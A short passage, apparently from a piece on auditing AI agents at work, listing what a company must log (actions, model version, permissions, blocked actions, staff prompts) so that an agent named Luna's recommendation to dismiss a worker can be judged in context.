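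For such comparisons, a company has to record its agent's actions, the model version, instructions and permissions in force at each moment, the notes the agent could read, and the actions that people blocked. It also has to keep every prompt from staff before a decision, because without them Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker would look unprompted.
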